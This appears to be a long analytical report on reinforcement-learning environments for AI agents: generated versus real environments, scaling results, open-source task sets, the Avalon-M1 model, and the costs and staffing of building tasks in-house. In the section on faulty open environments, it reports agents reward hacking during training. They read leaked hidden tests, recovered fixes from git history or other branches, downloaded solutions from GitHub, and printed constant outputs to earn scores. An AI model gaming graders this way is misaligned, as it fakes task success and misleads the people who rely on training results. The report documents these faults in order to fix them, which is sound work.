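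Unlike a replica, a generated insurance office also has no original to compare it with. The model makes up the rules for handling a claim from what it has read, and Song and colleagues warn that these rules may differ from those of real businesses. The difference is hard to measure. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that researchers have established methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done little work on measuring how closely it resembles the real thing.

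The graders also cover less. A database check can confirm that the agent sent a client a memo, but training the agent to give sound advice requires expert tasks.

Models trained in generated environments have had mixed results outside them. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only 526 of their environments, with no other training data. Its score rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on a general test of tool use. It also rose from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe, which uses real online services, even after the researchers had removed tasks that needed a graphical interface or an account with certain services. They also tested the 8-billion-parameter model that EnvScaler's makers had trained. That model had gained 13 points on multi-turn conversations in its makers' own evaluation, but it scored 17 points below the untrained model on the general test as a whole, so practice in generated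 environments can evidently improve one skill and damage others.

Some evidence suggests that training need not closely resemble the eventual work. Song and colleagues ranked their environments by similarity to the test environments, then trained one model on the more similar half and another on the less similar half. Both models improved by nearly the same amount. If that holds more widely, a developer could use invented offices to give its models useful general practice.

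An agent may not need to use the screen, because many business programs can take instructions directly from other software. An agent that worked only this way could do many office jobs. Orders for replicas of ordinary programs are good evidence that a developer wants an agent to use those programs as people do, but a lack of orders would not show that its agents can do only a narrow range of work.

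### How far generated environments replace real ones

The most careful attempt to measure the exchange rate comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models many times, varying the number of tasks, environments or rollouts per task while holding the others fixed. Their measure of failure is a loss, *L*, equal to minus the logarithm of the success rate, so a model that always succeeds has a loss of zero. Some of the loss, *L*∞, remains however much data the model gets. They describe the rest, the reducible loss, roughly as

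*L* − *L*∞ = *A* / *T*^a + *B* / *E*^b + *C* / *R*^c

where *T*, *E* and *R* are the numbers of tasks, environments and rollouts per task, and *A*, *B* and *C* are constants. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* determine how quickly each term shrinks as its number grows.

He and colleagues then divided new environments into two kinds. A new "world" is a different repository, website or application. A new "structure" is the same world with, for example, different editing tools or a test program that reports results in another format. Worlds had the highest exponent, 0.44, so doubling the number of distinct worlds cuts the worlds term by about 26% (2^−0.44 ≈ 0.74). Doubling the rollouts, which had an exponent of 0.11, cuts the rollout term by only about 7%.

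| What the developer increases | Exponent | Cut in its term from doubling | Increase needed to halve its term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct worlds | 0.44 | 26% | about 5 times |
| Structures | 0.28 | 18% | about 12 times |
| Tasks | about 0.26 | 16% | about 14 times |
| Rollouts per task | 0.11 | 7% | about 500 times |

The percentages apply to separate terms, which may differ in size, and the last figure in the table is far outside the range of the experiments. A simpler comparison supports the same ranking. The researchers gave a coding model 64 environments each time but varied how many repositories they came from. When all 64 were versions of one repository, the model solved 18.0% of problems in repositories it had never seen. It solved 22.4% with two repositories, 25.2% with four and 26.1% with eight.

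The last doubling added less than a point, perhaps partly because each repository then had only eight versions. The exponent for worlds is based on one to eleven worlds, so no one knows whether the three-hundredth website would help as much as the formula implies. Adding more tasks hardly helped when there were few environments, so a developer could not make up for a small collection by writing thousands of extra instructions for it.

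He and colleagues mixed real environments with ones generated by Agent World Model, in different proportions, to test how far the generated ones could replace the real ones. In an equal mix, a generated environment was worth about 0.71 of a real one. Success peaked at 2.4 generated environments for each real one. By a ratio of 8.5, the mix was no better than the real environments alone, and at 9.4 its success was 5% lower, the point they call collapse. Generated tasks reached that point at a ratio of 3.4 and generated rollouts at 1.4. Their explanation is that an environment made of code has to run, which ties it to something outside the model, while a model that learns from its own attempts has no comparable constraint.

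If the ratio held for office software, a developer with 300 real applications could add about 2,500 generated ones before the benefit disappeared. It may well not hold, because the researchers measured it with one 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics and code. Their environments are all variations on a single Python tool server, differing in details such as whether variables persist between steps, which is a much smaller change than inventing a hospital's record system.

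The models in the main experiments had 4 to 14 billion parameters. He and colleagues stand by the ranking but say the exact exponents may change for the largest models. They also calculate that new worlds are the best use of money until one costs more than about $40, and a $20,000 replica costs 500 times that. But their training runs cost only about $12 to $400 at the prices they quote. A lab that spends millions on a run can justify paying far more for each world.

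LongCat is the main evidence from a larger model, and it is more favourable to generated environments. Meituan reports that the model kept improving on several outside tests of agents while training on generated tasks alone. Its τ²-Bench score rose from 78.8 before reinforcement learning to 87.1 after reinforcement learning without the deliberate faults. This is consistent with the collapse ratio, because Meituan compared its model with the same model before training, while He and colleagues compared generated environments with real ones. Training in generated environments can be much better than no training and still worse than training in real ones. Meituan did not publish a comparison of generated and real environments for a model of that size.

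Two other studies from 2026 suggest that a developer can get more out of the environments it already has. Huang and colleagues changed what the agent encountered, for example by hiding an object it needed or blocking a shortcut it relied on, without altering the underlying software or its graders. They chose each change to target the agent's weaknesses. In the comparison on real GitHub issues, the agent scored 54.8% with advice from 300 of these altered environments, higher than with advice from either the originals or the planted bugs. The gains were smaller when they trained a model's weights. On one set of text-based household tasks, average success rose from 85.5% to 88.4%.

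In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*, Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made existing environments harder in up to ten rounds while keeping each task's goal. For example, an agent that could once open a document directly might now have to look up a link and prepare an export first. One model's success rate on a set of office-style tasks fell from 83% to 6%. They then trained models of 4 to 35 billion parameters to imitate attempts made in the harder versions. In all nine comparisons, these models beat others trained on the same number of attempts in the ordinary versions, by 7 to 14.6 points. Some of that gain may come from length, since attempts at harder tasks have more steps to learn from. The results are also for imitation, not reinforcement learning.

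Neither study tested adding new worlds, so the ranking that He and colleagues found still stands. But the results show that an old collection is more valuable than it looks, because its owner can keep making the environments harder as its models improve. A monitor would therefore need an inventory of the environments the developer owned on the day an agreement took effect to judge what a lack of purchases meant.

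## What open-source environment collections can supply

Researchers and companies also publish environments that any developer can download for free, without going through a vendor. At the end of 2026, these offer plenty of practice in programming, mathematics and command-line work, but much less in long professional office tasks. Many have faults that a developer must fix before training on them.

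### Frameworks and catalogues

Some of the best-known open-source projects supply few tasks of their own. OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face launched in 2025 (Hugging Face, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*), mainly provides a common format that any training program can use to reset an environment, send it an action and read the result. Other software provides the graders, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). The project's committee includes Nvidia, Microsoft and two companies that sell environments, Mercor and Fleet AI (full list in OpenEnv's documentation). The shared format lets a developer replace a vendor's environments with downloaded or home-made ones and keep the same training system.

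General Reasoning's OpenReward and Nvidia's NeMo Gym do a similar job and differ mainly in when they return a reward. According to the programmers' guide *generate-ors-env*, OpenReward returns one with every tool call and NeMo Gym returns one after the whole attempt, while OpenEnv leaves scoring to outside code.

Open-source environments are available in online catalogues. Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub in August 2025 and gathered more than 400 environments and tests in two months through bounties and a residency programme (Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025)). By spring 2026, Hugging Face's catalogue held more than 4,000 environments, and the Environments Hub and OpenReward together held several thousand more, according to *the ultimate guide to rl environments*. OpenReward reported just over 330 at its public beta that year, according to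 AI Engineer's *General Reasoning*, so most of those several thousand were probably on the Environments Hub.

These counts are a poor guide to how much training the catalogues offer. One entry in OpenEnv's *Environments*, named Echo, only checks that a program has connected properly. *Open RL*, on OpenReward, consists of 40 science and mathematics questions published by the vendor Turing, with a single tool for submitting the answer. By contrast, *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 100 generators that can produce virtually unlimited problems in algebra, logic and games. *InternBootcamp Technical Report* (2025) covers more than 1,000 reasoning tasks in eight fields. Both collections train reasoning but teach an agent little about using office software.

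Licences also vary, since code on OpenReward stays in each maker's own repository and each maker can choose the terms. Open RL has the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. A stricter licence might deter a company that feared a lawsuit, but probably not one that was already willing to break an agreement on general agents.

### Task sets

The most useful downloads are large sets of tasks with their graders, mostly for programming. SWE-rebench V2 automatically converts GitHub fixes into tasks and extends this method to more programming languages. SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym also contain repair tasks in real repositories, and Endless Terminals covers command-line tasks.

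Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, has published a broader set. Its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), lists about 3,000 tasks in software engineering, 2,000 in web development, and 1,000 each in reproducing known security bugs, knowledge work and composing music. The knowledge-work tasks come closest to what developers pay professionals to write. To make such tasks for its own models, Xiaomi had AI agents fill a workspace with real or realistic files and imitation software, then write the instructions and rubrics. This process produced thousands of environments, so the public set is probably only a sample.

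Xiaomi tested the release on a model with 9 billion parameters. It first trained the model to imitate its larger MiMo models, then used reinforcement learning on the public tasks. On JobBench, a test of professional work, imitation raised the score from 2.6 to 18.3, and the knowledge-work tasks raised it to 25.2. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, imitation raised the score from 5.0% to 30.3%, and the public tasks added less than three points. The public tasks helped much more on Terminal-Bench, a command-line test, where they raised the score from 37.1 to 52.8. The free tasks are useful, but most of the improvement in office work came from imitating stronger models that Xiaomi already had.

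For the coding tasks of its larger models, Xiaomi used GitHub, its employees' own requests and public task sets, and also bought from data vendors.

### Avalon-M1, a broad agent from a small firm

General Reasoning has made the fullest public attempt to train a broad agent without vendors. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a paper with only eight authors, describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained in 147 environments. The firm built most of these itself and took the rest from open-source projects.

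Avalon-M1 can work alone or as an organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, which share files and a message board. Every copy gets the same reward for the joint result.

| Sector | Environments | Tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 48 | 91,483 | 4.2% |
| Science and education | 22 | 1,864,593 | 84.7% |
| Financial services | 21 | 10,116 | 0.5% |
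| Life sciences and healthcare | 16 | 20,552 | 0.9% |
| Information and media | 15 | 198,425 | 9.0% |
| Recreation and games | 13 | 5,452 | 0.2% |
| Professional services | 8 | 10,619 | 0.5% |
| Industry and infrastructure | 4 | 199 | less than 0.1% |
| Total | 147 | 2,201,439 | 100% |

In 200 training steps, the model practised only 30,509 different tasks, or 1.4% of the 2.2 million available. By Foody's account, some developers might buy more than that from Mercor in one month. The training program picked an environment and then a task from it, so the huge science collections did not crowd out the rest. A leading lab would want more tasks for a larger model and a longer run, but Avalon-M1 suggests that a developer can cover many fields with a modest number of tasks.

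The coverage is uneven. Professional services has eight environments, and industry has four, each with about 50 tasks. General Reasoning mainly built environments for subjects its staff already understood: quantitative finance, scientific research, machine learning and long programming projects. Its in-house environments for long tasks include six about betting and 15 in which agents build a program from scratch, such as a version of the Redis database in Rust. It also built simulations and knowledge-work tasks to add variety.

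All the open-source environments that Zarov and colleagues name, except the MiMo release, are for mathematical proofs, coding or the command line. The downloaded environments seem to have given the firm more practice in fields where tasks were already plentiful, while most of the variety of fields came from its own work.

Training improved the model's organisations on 12 of 16 benchmarks not used in training, and the average rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Some of the biggest gains were in work that several agents can divide. Scores rose from 34.7% to 54.8% on a test of research with a search tool, and from 24.1% to 41.5% on FrontierFinance, a test of professional finance work.

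Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super is a good comparison for Avalon-M1 because they share a base model. With each model in its better setup, Avalon-M1 scored higher on every benchmark. Working as a single agent, it scored 27.5% to Nemotron's 11.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult coding test, and 21.4% to 9.2% on JobBench. With eight hires, its JobBench score rose to 37.0%.

The difference can't be credited to the environments alone, because the two companies used different training methods and starting examples, and General Reasoning ran all the tests itself. The organisations also used far more compute per task than a single agent. When the researchers made one agent write as much as the whole organisation did, it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's advantage. Inkling Small, a larger model that had learned from a stronger one, still did much better at coding, scoring 47.1% on SWE-Bench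 Pro. A score of 37.0% on JobBench is also far below what reliable office work would require.

General Reasoning also relied on another developer's model. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the model on 38,374 worked examples from GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It also used GLM-5.2 to grade tasks with rubrics. A leading developer would not need outside help because it could use one of its own models for both jobs. Xiaomi, for example, graded its general office tasks with a MiMo model.

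A small firm trained an agent across eight sectors using in-house or open-source environments. A monitor who tracked only vendors' orders could have missed the project.

### What was wrong with the open environments

General Reasoning had trouble with nearly all the open environments. During training, the firm made 305 fixes to 114 of its environment repositories, including some it had built itself. Every one to three days, it audited between 10,000 and 100,000 training sessions for agents that had reached the right score in the wrong way. It discovered many of the faults only when the model exploited them, so a developer can't find them all by reading the code.

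Sixty environments, including in-house ones, leaked some form of the reference answer to the agent, usually through feedback or error messages. After each failed attempt, SWE-rebench V2 listed every hidden test by name and showed whether it had passed, which an agent could use to work out what the grader checked for. General Reasoning cut the feedback down to whether the answer was correct, the score and the number of tests passed.

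Two open-source collections left solutions where an agent could find them through git, which programmers use to store every version of a program. SWE-Gym included each repository's complete history, so the agent could look up the later version in which a human had fixed the bug. SWE-smith, the collection of planted bugs, added each bug to a working program as a change not yet saved in git, so one command showed the bug and another removed it.

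The MiMo release had a similar fault, although Xiaomi describes unusually careful screening. Xiaomi deleted later versions from the history, blocked the network and had a "hack agent" attack the environments until it found no more ways to cheat. Yet General Reasoning found the finished code on another branch of the repository in 519 of the 2,698 coding tasks. Either Xiaomi published some tasks without cleaning them, or the hack agent missed a simple way to cheat.

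General Reasoning rebuilt the repositories so that agents could not reach anything later than the start of the task. Some agents then got the answer from the internet. In one audit of the OpenSWE collection, agents downloaded the repository or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The firm could not disconnect the sandboxes from the internet, because agents need to download ordinary software packages for many tasks. It had to build a filter that checks each request and allows or refuses particular sites, pages and actions. The filter needed careful design because public package servers also hold later versions of the programs that the agents are supposed to repair.

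In 16 environments, an agent could earn much of the score by giving the same answer every time or by another trivial method. The clearest examples come from General Reasoning's own environments. In one, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in a browser. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest attempt's score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

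Another environment asked for code that could tell valid cryptographic data from invalid data. The grader multiplied the share of valid cases that the code got right by the share of invalid ones. A program that always answers "valid" gets 1 × 0 = 0, as it should, but one that guesses at random gets ½ × ½ = ¼. On the real scoring scale, the firm calculated, a random guesser would have earned eight times as much as a partly working program. One of its remedies was a measure known as Youden's *J*:

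*J* = (share of valid cases right) + (share of invalid cases right) − 1

Here the constant answer scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the random guesser scores ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. The firm also added automatic checks to confirm that trivial programs score roughly zero.

Some open-source tasks were incomplete or wrongly graded. R2E-Gym included tasks with no problem statement. TMax-15K, another public set, lacked oracle programs, which supply a known correct result, for 982 of its tasks. Without an oracle program, a developer can't be sure that the task is possible or that the grader accepts the right answer. General Reasoning found wrong grading or broken tasks in 34 environments across its collection. It repaired the tasks, dropped them or replaced their reference answers.

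These faults mean that free environments take more work to use than they appear to, but buying environments does not avoid the problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one vendor's founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations". General Reasoning's in-house environments also had serious faults.

Developers may soon be able to skip much of this repair work, because General Reasoning plans to release corrected versions of popular open environments, along with new ones of its own. The release would also make the free collections a better substitute for bought ones.

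### Which kinds of work the collections cover

One researcher told Barber and Denain that code and mathematics are "most plentiful", and the public task sets fit that description. A developer that stopped buying coding tasks could replace many of them with downloads. Replacing tasks that use professional software, or that take an accountant or a lawyer several days, would be harder.

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted to train agents outside coding but found far fewer tasks and ready environments there, so in *OpenForge RL* they had AI agents build and test new ones. They ended up with 343 tasks for everyday tools such as email and helpdesk software, 252 for operating a computer through its screen and 900 for web browsing, which they promise to release. SWE-smith, by comparison, has 50,000 coding tasks.

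Even so, the few hundred tasks had a measurable effect. Yu and colleagues measured how often a model completed an everyday task in all three attempts. The rate rose from 14.3% to 21.7% after the model imitated a stronger one, and to 31.7% after reinforcement learning. The agents remained poor at recovering from their own errors, which matters a great deal in longer work.

For office documents, the most promising recent project is *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Baidu. It produced 4,000 tasks without asking professionals to write them, starting from 10,000 samples of web text and a public list of what people do in different occupations. A language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, picked out the texts that described work with files and turned each one into an outline of a job. It then searched the web for real documents that fitted the job,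 and wrote an instruction and a rubric with about 15 items. Claude Opus 4.5 completed each task to provide a reference answer. If that answer failed an item in the rubric, the pipeline either corrected the item or had Claude revise the answer.

They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 3,000 of the tasks by imitation, then on the other 1,000 by reinforcement learning. Its score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, rose from 32.4% to 45.3% after the first stage and to 51.0% after the second. Claude Opus 4.5 itself scored 72.6%. Another AI model assigned these scores using a rubric, so 51.0% does not mean that the small model matched a professional on half the tasks.

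Real documents make these tasks more realistic than ones with invented files, but the documents come from the public web, so they don't include firms' private records. Pan and colleagues also excluded files longer than 50 pages. Claude needed 18 steps on average to finish a task, while the longest expert tasks that vendors sell take a person up to a month. A model wrote the rubrics, so they may omit things an experienced accountant would notice at once.

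The method may matter more than the 4,000 tasks, because Pan and colleagues have published their code and a leading developer could run it at a much larger scale with its own models in place of Claude and Qwen. General Reasoning trained its agents on attempts that lasted up to five hours, so its planned release should help supply longer tasks, though many of the longest involve building software or betting.

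Open-source collections now cover programming better than they cover the professions. Until that changes, developers can't download a good replacement for long legal or accounting tasks, so vendors will still learn something from orders for them.

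## What it would cost to stop buying

A developer that stopped buying environments would have to pay people to make the replicas and expert tasks that it could neither download nor generate well. At early 2026 prices, a first collection broad enough for office work would cost roughly $100 million. Few start-ups could afford that, but OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about that much on computing every day or two. The bigger expense would come later, because the developer would have to keep replacing tasks that become too easy as its model improves.

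### What vendors charge

A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel. Good copies of complex products cost much more, and one person told Barber and Denain that a faithful Slack replica might cost around $300,000. Several of their interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000.

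The task range is the most reliable of these figures because buyers and sellers gave it independently. The $300,000 comes from a single interviewee. All of the prices date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones are scarce. In November 2026, 硅星人 reported that a trace of one user's actions in an application could fetch 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) from Chinese developers, and a work scenario with every step recorded could fetch around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). The founder of one profitable AI application was tempted by what DeepSeek and others would pay, and a friend at DeepSeek advised him to give up the product and sell the data.

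Those prices are close to what American developers pay for finished tasks, but someone still has to turn each trace into an instruction and a grader. A developer that bought traces to make its own tasks would therefore save little and would still be buying data from others.

Experts' pay sets a minimum price for some tasks. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, $1,000 buys two and a half hours, which is too little time to write and check a task that would take a lawyer a full day. At $50 an hour, the lowest rate in OpenAI's Stagecraft project, it buys 20 hours. An average of $1,000 per task is reasonable for a mix of coding and ordinary office work, but too low for a collection of mostly legal or medical tasks.

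### A worked budget

A simple formula gives the cost of a first collection:

*Cost* = *f* × (*S* × *p*_S + *K* × *p*_K + *T* × *p*_T)

*S*, *K* and *T* are the numbers of simple replicas, complex replicas and tasks, and each *p* is the price of one. The factor *f* accounts for the work a new team will have to redo because of inexperience.

No developer has published the quantities it would need, so the ones here are assumptions: 150 simple replicas, 50 complex ones and 50,000 tasks. They are at least of a plausible size. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for one product, and 50,000 is the number of tasks that, by Foody's account, some developers might order from Mercor in a month. The calculation then runs as follows:

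- 150 simple replicas at $20,000 cost $3 million.
- 50 complex replicas at $300,000 cost $15 million.
- 50,000 tasks at $1,000 cost $50 million.
- The sum is $68 million, and a 50% allowance for rework (*f* = 1.5) raises it to $102 million.

| Assumption changed | Before rework | With 50% for rework |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 million | $102 million |
| Tasks cost $200 each | $28 million | $42 million |
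| Tasks cost $2,000 each | $118 million | $177 million |
| One task in fifty costs $20,000 | $87 million | $131 million |
| All 200 replicas are simple | $54 million | $81 million |
| All 200 replicas are complex | $110 million | $165 million |
| Half the tasks come free from public code | $43 million | $65 million |

The price per task affects the total most. Raising it from the bottom of the usual range to the top adds $135 million, while making every replica complex instead of simple adds $84 million. A few very expensive tasks also have a large effect. In the row where one task in fifty costs $20,000, those thousand tasks account for 29% of all spending on tasks.

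The allowance for rework is a guess. If a team discards a share *d* of the tasks it makes, it must make 1/(1 − *d*) tasks for each one it keeps, so a factor of 1.5 means discarding one task in three. Even well-known task sets can have a higher share of faulty tasks. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the set of real GitHub issues, and that a spot check found substantive problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks. Discarding that share would raise the factor to about 2.5 and the total to $167 million. But many faulty tasks need only a corrected test, which costs less than a new task.

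Purchased environments have faults too. Chinese developers have begun to train models with and without a purchased set to see whether it helps, and some have blacklisted suppliers after discovering how messy the data was. An in-house team has an advantage because it can run this test on its first hundred tasks and correct its methods before making the next thousand.

The budget leaves out the engineers who run the sandboxes and the software that manages contractors, both of which a large developer already has. It also leaves out private code. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups just for their code repositories, which can supply coding tasks that no competitor has.

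### Whether building alone is cheaper than buying

The formula uses vendors' prices, and a developer's own costs could be lower or higher. The obvious saving is the vendor's margin. Mercor keeps about a third of its revenue after paying contractors, according to 茄子's figures for the second quarter of 2026. If that margin were typical, goods that cost $68 million to buy would cost about $45 million to make, and a 50% allowance for rework would bring the total back to $68 million. With the same allowance, the total would be $102 million if the developer saved none of the margin. The developer would save only part of it, so a total between $68 million and $102 million is reasonable, provided the start-ups that sell replicas, which don't publish their margins, have margins similar to Mercor's.

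A developer working alone, however, can't share the cost with other buyers. Suppose a vendor spends $60,000 on a replica and sells it to five developers for $20,000 each. The vendor makes a $40,000 profit, and each buyer pays a third of the replica's cost. A developer that builds the same replica itself pays the full $60,000. If every item in the budget worked this way, the total would triple to $204 million, or $306 million with rework.

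This is probably too pessimistic. Exclusive deals cost four to five times the ordinary price, and in the example a vendor would want about $100,000 to give up its other sales. But Kourabi and Patel write that most environment start-ups keep their products closed and supply them to the labs under exclusive contracts. If the quoted prices come mainly from those contracts, they already cover the full cost of production and need no adjustment. Barber and Denain don't specify whether their range of $200 to $2,000 is for exclusive or shared tasks, so the public figures don't show how much sharing is worth.

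Vendors' investors also keep prices down. A start-up with venture capital can sell below cost while it competes for its first large customers, and Kourabi and Patel think that Anthropic encourages a large number of vendors partly because vendors attract investors who subsidise the work. An in-house team has no such subsidy, so the developer would pay the full cost of each task, which may be higher than the price it used to pay.

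These extra costs are unlikely to deter a large developer. Some buyers already pay four or five times the ordinary price so that competitors cannot train on the same material. A developer willing to pay that premium for a commercial advantage would probably also pay 50% more, or even three times as much, to hide a breach of an agreement.

### Computing costs for the same tasks

Making a task is only part of the expense of training on it. The model also has to attempt the task many times, using computing that the developer could have used for something else. The best-known estimate comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds software engineering environments. The paper starts from the $15 that xAI charged customers per million tokens (pieces of text) written by its Grok 4 model, and treats this price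 as the value of the computing because xAI could have sold it.

In their experience, an attempt at a leading developer's tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Attempts were growing roughly fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. They took 64 attempts per task from the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, and assumed that a developer would use each task five times across its experiments and final training runs. The rest is multiplication:

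- One attempt costs 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $7.50.
- One training run costs 64 × $7.50 = $480 per task.
- Five runs cost $2,400 per task.

For the 50,000 tasks in the worked budget, this comes to $120 million, slightly more than the cost of making the whole collection.

Erdil and colleagues argue from this that developers should buy better and more expensive tasks. Tasks and computing are each worth more when the other is good, so a developer that spends $2,400 on computing for a $100 task wastes most of the $2,400. They predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. Five months later, the people Barber and Denain interviewed still described $200 to $2,000 as normal. Too few prices have become public since then to tell whether the prediction came true.

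Mechanize benefits if customers believe that cheap tasks are wasteful. The argument is also incomplete, because complementarity gives a developer a reason to spend more on tasks when it spends more on computing but does not determine the ratio between the two. A developer could keep its spending on tasks at a tenth of its spending on computing, which would be $240 per task here, and raise both for years.

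A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a much lower cost estimate for a hard software engineering task. It assumes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, for a total of $10 to $1,000. Mechanize's 320 attempts (64 × 5) fall within that range of attempts, so the disagreement is about the price of each one.

Two changes to Mechanize's inputs would remove it. The first is to exclude xAI's profit from the price customers pay. If the computing costs a third of that price, an attempt costs $2.50. The second is to assume a shorter average attempt. Developers also train on many short tasks, so the average might still be 100,000 tokens, which would lower the cost further to $0.50. The first change is more doubtful, because a developer that is turning customers away for lack of chips gives up the full $15 when it uses those chips for training, while one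 with spare chips gives up only the running costs.

Another participant objected that this whole range was ten or a hundred times too low, because a developer would want about 100 training steps with about 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts in total. That is believable for a replica with a hundred tasks, which would get 100 attempts each, but it seems far too many for a single task, since the model would normally have mastered it, or the developer given up on it, long before then.

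| Estimate | Attempts per task | Cost of one attempt | Cost per task | Cost of 50,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 320 | $7.50 | $2,400 | $120 million |
| The same, with shorter attempts and no profit margin | 320 | $0.50 | $160 | $8 million |
| Redwood Research discussion, low end | 100 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.5 million |
| Redwood Research discussion, high end | 1,000 | $1 | $1,000 | $50 million |
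| Objection in the same discussion | 10,000 | $0.10 to $1 | $1,000 to $10,000 | $50 million to $500 million |

The true figure is probably between $8 million and $120 million for tasks of mixed length, and toward the top of that range for long office tasks. It matters to a monitor because it affects what a developer would do without vendors. If computing is cheap compared with tasks, the developer can afford to waste some on mediocre material, including environments that a language model writes for about a dollar each. If computing is expensive, the developer has a stronger reason to pay lawyers and accountants for good tasks, which people outside the company are more likely to notice.

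### Replacing worn-out tasks

A replica lasts for years, but a developer might drop a task once the model passes about 70% of attempts. Of the $102 million in the worked budget, $27 million goes to replicas and $75 million to tasks that the developer will eventually have to replace.

The yearly cost depends on how often the developer has to replace its tasks. Replacing a set of 50,000 costs $75 million, so the developer would spend $75 million a year if each set lasted a year, $150 million if it lasted six months, and $900 million if it lasted one month. The last figure is nine times the cost of the first collection and about as much as the largest spending plan reported for any developer. No developer has published how long its tasks last. Orders of 50,000 tasks a month would not prove that tasks last only a month, because the customer may also be moving into new fields.

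A developer can make its tasks last longer by preparing them at different levels of difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested including some that the model never passes, some that it passes 5% of the time and some that it passes 30% of the time. The easier tasks stop being useful first, and by then the model may have begun to pass some of those that were once too hard. A developer that expected to lose its vendors could therefore build up a stock of tasks beyond its current model's ability. But a task that nobody passes may be broken. To find out, the developer has to pay a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer, which adds to the cost of the tasks that would last longest.

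Old tasks also keep some of their value. Kourabi and Patel report that developers save records of earlier attempts and reuse them in other stages of training, such as mid-training, which comes between pretraining on general text and reinforcement learning. Earlier experiments with altered environments suggest that a developer can also make an old task harder instead of commissioning a new one. Neither method adds knowledge of a profession that the existing tasks don't cover.

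New tasks will probably cost more than the ones they replace, because a better model needs harder problems, which take better-paid people longer to write. Erdil and colleagues expect the work to shift to full-time experts who spend months learning a subject before writing tasks for it. At $3,000 a task, the same set of 50,000 would cost $225 million, including the 50% allowance for rework. But an in-house team should waste less as it gains experience, and that allowance might fall well below 50% in the second year.

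### Compared with what developers already spend

Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, about ten times the cost of the first collection. One founder told Barber and Denain that contracts often reach seven figures a quarter or more, and a researcher at a neolab had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. If a dozen vendors had split $1 billion equally, each would have received about $21 million a quarter, well above those contracts.

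In AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), the speaker Sean Cai gives an even larger estimate of $10–15 billion a year in data spending for each lab. He does not establish what the estimate covers. The vendor Mercor received only about $560 million from all its AI-developer customers in the first half of 2026, so if Cai's estimate is even roughly right, most of the money must go to something other than bought environments and tasks, such as a lab's own staff or the computing used to generate data.

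Computing costs far more than the worked budget. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The first collection would cost about 0.5% of that. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. The two projections may not cover the same things, but even replacing every task every month, at $900 million a year, would cost less than 5% of the smaller figure, $19 billion.

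Anthropic could afford it just as easily. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. The first collection would cost slightly less than one day of that spending. In 2023, it would have cost almost a quarter of the $433 million Anthropic spent on computing that year. If computing budgets keep growing faster than the price of tasks, cost will become even less of a barrier.

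For smaller developers, the cost is still serious. EconoTimes cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers together pay American data firms $500 million a year. That averages $83 million each and covers much more than environments. The worked budget would exceed that average, and would equal more than 200 contracts for a neolab that signs them at $300,000 to $500,000 each. Such a company could build a cheaper collection from generated environments and public code, as General Reasoning did, but it would probably get a weaker agent for office work.

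The purchase signal is therefore more dependable for mid-sized developers, which would save significant money by continuing to buy. A monitor should assume that the largest developers can pay whatever in-house building costs, but money may not be enough to replace vendors quickly. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of making more tasks at the quality customers required limited its revenue. A developer building alone would face the same difficulty with less experience.

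## How many people it takes and how long

A developer making 50,000 tasks itself would need roughly 280 to 560 person-years of work, or 560 to 1,100 full-time people for six months. The largest developers could easily pay that many people, but would find it harder to recruit professionals in dozens of fields, teach them to write tasks and check their work. Vendors already have organisations that do this.

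The estimate allows 10 to 20 hours per task, even when the instruction is only a paragraph long, because much of that time goes into making sure the grader gives the right score.

### Making one expert task

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent in bookkeeping and asks an accountant to write a task. The agent must compare a small company's ledger with its bank statements, correct the errors and explain them in a memo.

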